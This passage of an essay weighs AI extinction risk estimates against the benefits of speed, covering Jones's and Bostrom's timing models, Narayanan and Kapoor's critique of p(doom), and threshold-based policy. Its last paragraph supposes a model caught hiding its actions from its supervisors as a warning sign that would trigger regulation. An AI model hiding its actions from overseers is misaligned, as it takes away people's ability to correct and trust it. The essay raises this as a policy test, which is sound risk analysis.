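| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Immediate infinite consumption, same death rate |
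|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make so much difference because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction takes away, and they don't lose value as people get richer. This gives techno-optimists a better argument than denying the danger. Andreessen could accept the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% or 10% and still want to go ahead, as long as he expected AI to lengthen lives and not just raise incomes. He would, however, have to defend that expectation.

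Jones's limits apply only when the alternative is never using AI. Someone offered a 29% risk today might do better to wait until safety research had lowered it, an option Jones leaves out. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would think it much worse. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model considers pauses. In August 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error and that, with the error corrected, pausing is the better choice in some cases. Since a coding error can hide the case for a pause, the output of such models is not conclusive.

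Bostrom's paper considers when to launch a superintelligence. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is now or never, launching increases life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. But he also considers waiting while safety improves. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%, wait about three years when it is 20%, and wait about seven when it is 50%.

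His model overstates the short-run harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. About 62 million people actually die each year, or 0.75% of the population. Using that death rate in the same formula changes the advice at a starting risk of 5% from launching at once to waiting a little over two years.

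Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he stressed that a full answer would need factors he had set aside, including minimising the risk of extinction for its own sake. *Full speed ahead*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, reads the paper as mostly favouring speed and calls that position abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and has less time to wait than most people, so he should be more impatient on Bostrom's reasoning.

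### The case for refusing to give a number

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and there are serious reasons to think nobody can supply a useful one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton state these reasons best in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

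One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence closely enough to count. Another is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they know how impact energy relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining method is personal judgment, and the judgments vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

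A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers for a whole career without it showing in their scores.

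They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "experts guessed 5%" isn't one. This is their strongest point, though governments spend heavily on armies to prepare for wars whose probability nobody can calculate.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) makes a narrower objection, to the term rather than to probability itself. He thinks the term confuses people, puts off those who aren't used to probabilities, and has become a sign of group membership. One of his readers imagined Alice, who puts p(doom) at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5%. Both think people will probably lose power to AI but survive, and only Alice calls that doom. King recommends that people who understand probability describe exactly which event they mean.

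Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use the probability estimates. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, much as Pascal argued that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. An official who reasoned this way could justify almost any restriction.

The worry is justified for probabilities like one in a trillion, but 1% is far higher than that. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than 1% in any given year. The break-even calculation above also uses a finite loss and works without counting future generations. Its weakness is that nobody could detect a change of 0.07 percentage points in the risk of extinction. A rule's supporters might even be wrong about whether it raises or lowers the risk, since strict enough enforcement could help a future dictator. When the thresholds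 are this low, most of the argument should be about r.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a firmer conclusion than their argument supports. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. As a reader replied, the risk could also be high, and a cautious government would want its policies to help in that case too. A legislator's vote depends on a probability even if she declines to state one. If she rejects a year's delay that would cut the risk by a tenth, she is acting as though the risk is below about 0.7%.

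### Ranges, comparisons and warning signs

An investor who distrusts precise figures could give a range, which would still give his critics a specific claim to dispute. For a range of 0.01% to 1%, the second table on delay shows that a year's delay can't be worthwhile at the bottom, and must remove about 7% of the risk to be worthwhile at the top.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, varies the risk from 0% to 2% and separately varies how much of it spending can remove. On average, the best policy is to spend more than 8% of national income a year on reducing the risk, even without counting future generations. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. His ranges for effectiveness are guesses, so the 8% figure deserves little trust, but a sceptic can see which assumption to dispute.

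A range can also mislead if people look only at its middle. Someone who is 90% sure that AI poses no danger, and otherwise thinks the risk is 10%, has an overall estimate of 1%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns of the opposite mistake, using a single average that hides how likely the true risk is to be small. The average matters for deciding what to do, and the spread shows how much new evidence could change the decision.

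It is even easier to compare the risk with a threshold. A legislator considering a year's delay doesn't need to know whether the risk is 3% or 8%, only whether it is high enough to justify the delay. A campaigner for a pause argues in *Cutting AI safety down to size* that a 5% chance of catastrophe is more than enough to justify one, and that differences above that level rarely change what to do. The investors could name their own threshold, such as 1%, and say whether they think the risk is above or below it.

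They could also name warning signs. In one version of Bostrom's model, the people in charge don't know whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, but they test it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. They do better if they launch sooner after passes and later after failures than if they fix a date in advance, as long as they are willing to act on the results. The signs have to be specific. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour forecasting milestones in AI, point out that one popular forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" was really about passing exams.

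Horowitz has said that governments should regulate AI when something happens that needs regulating. He could specify in advance what would count. For example, if two independent teams caught a model hiding its actions from its supervisors, a rule could bar the developer from releasing it until it passed a new test. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could both support that rule, because the second person would expect it to apply rarely, if ever. The second person would still have reason to check that safe models pass the tests.
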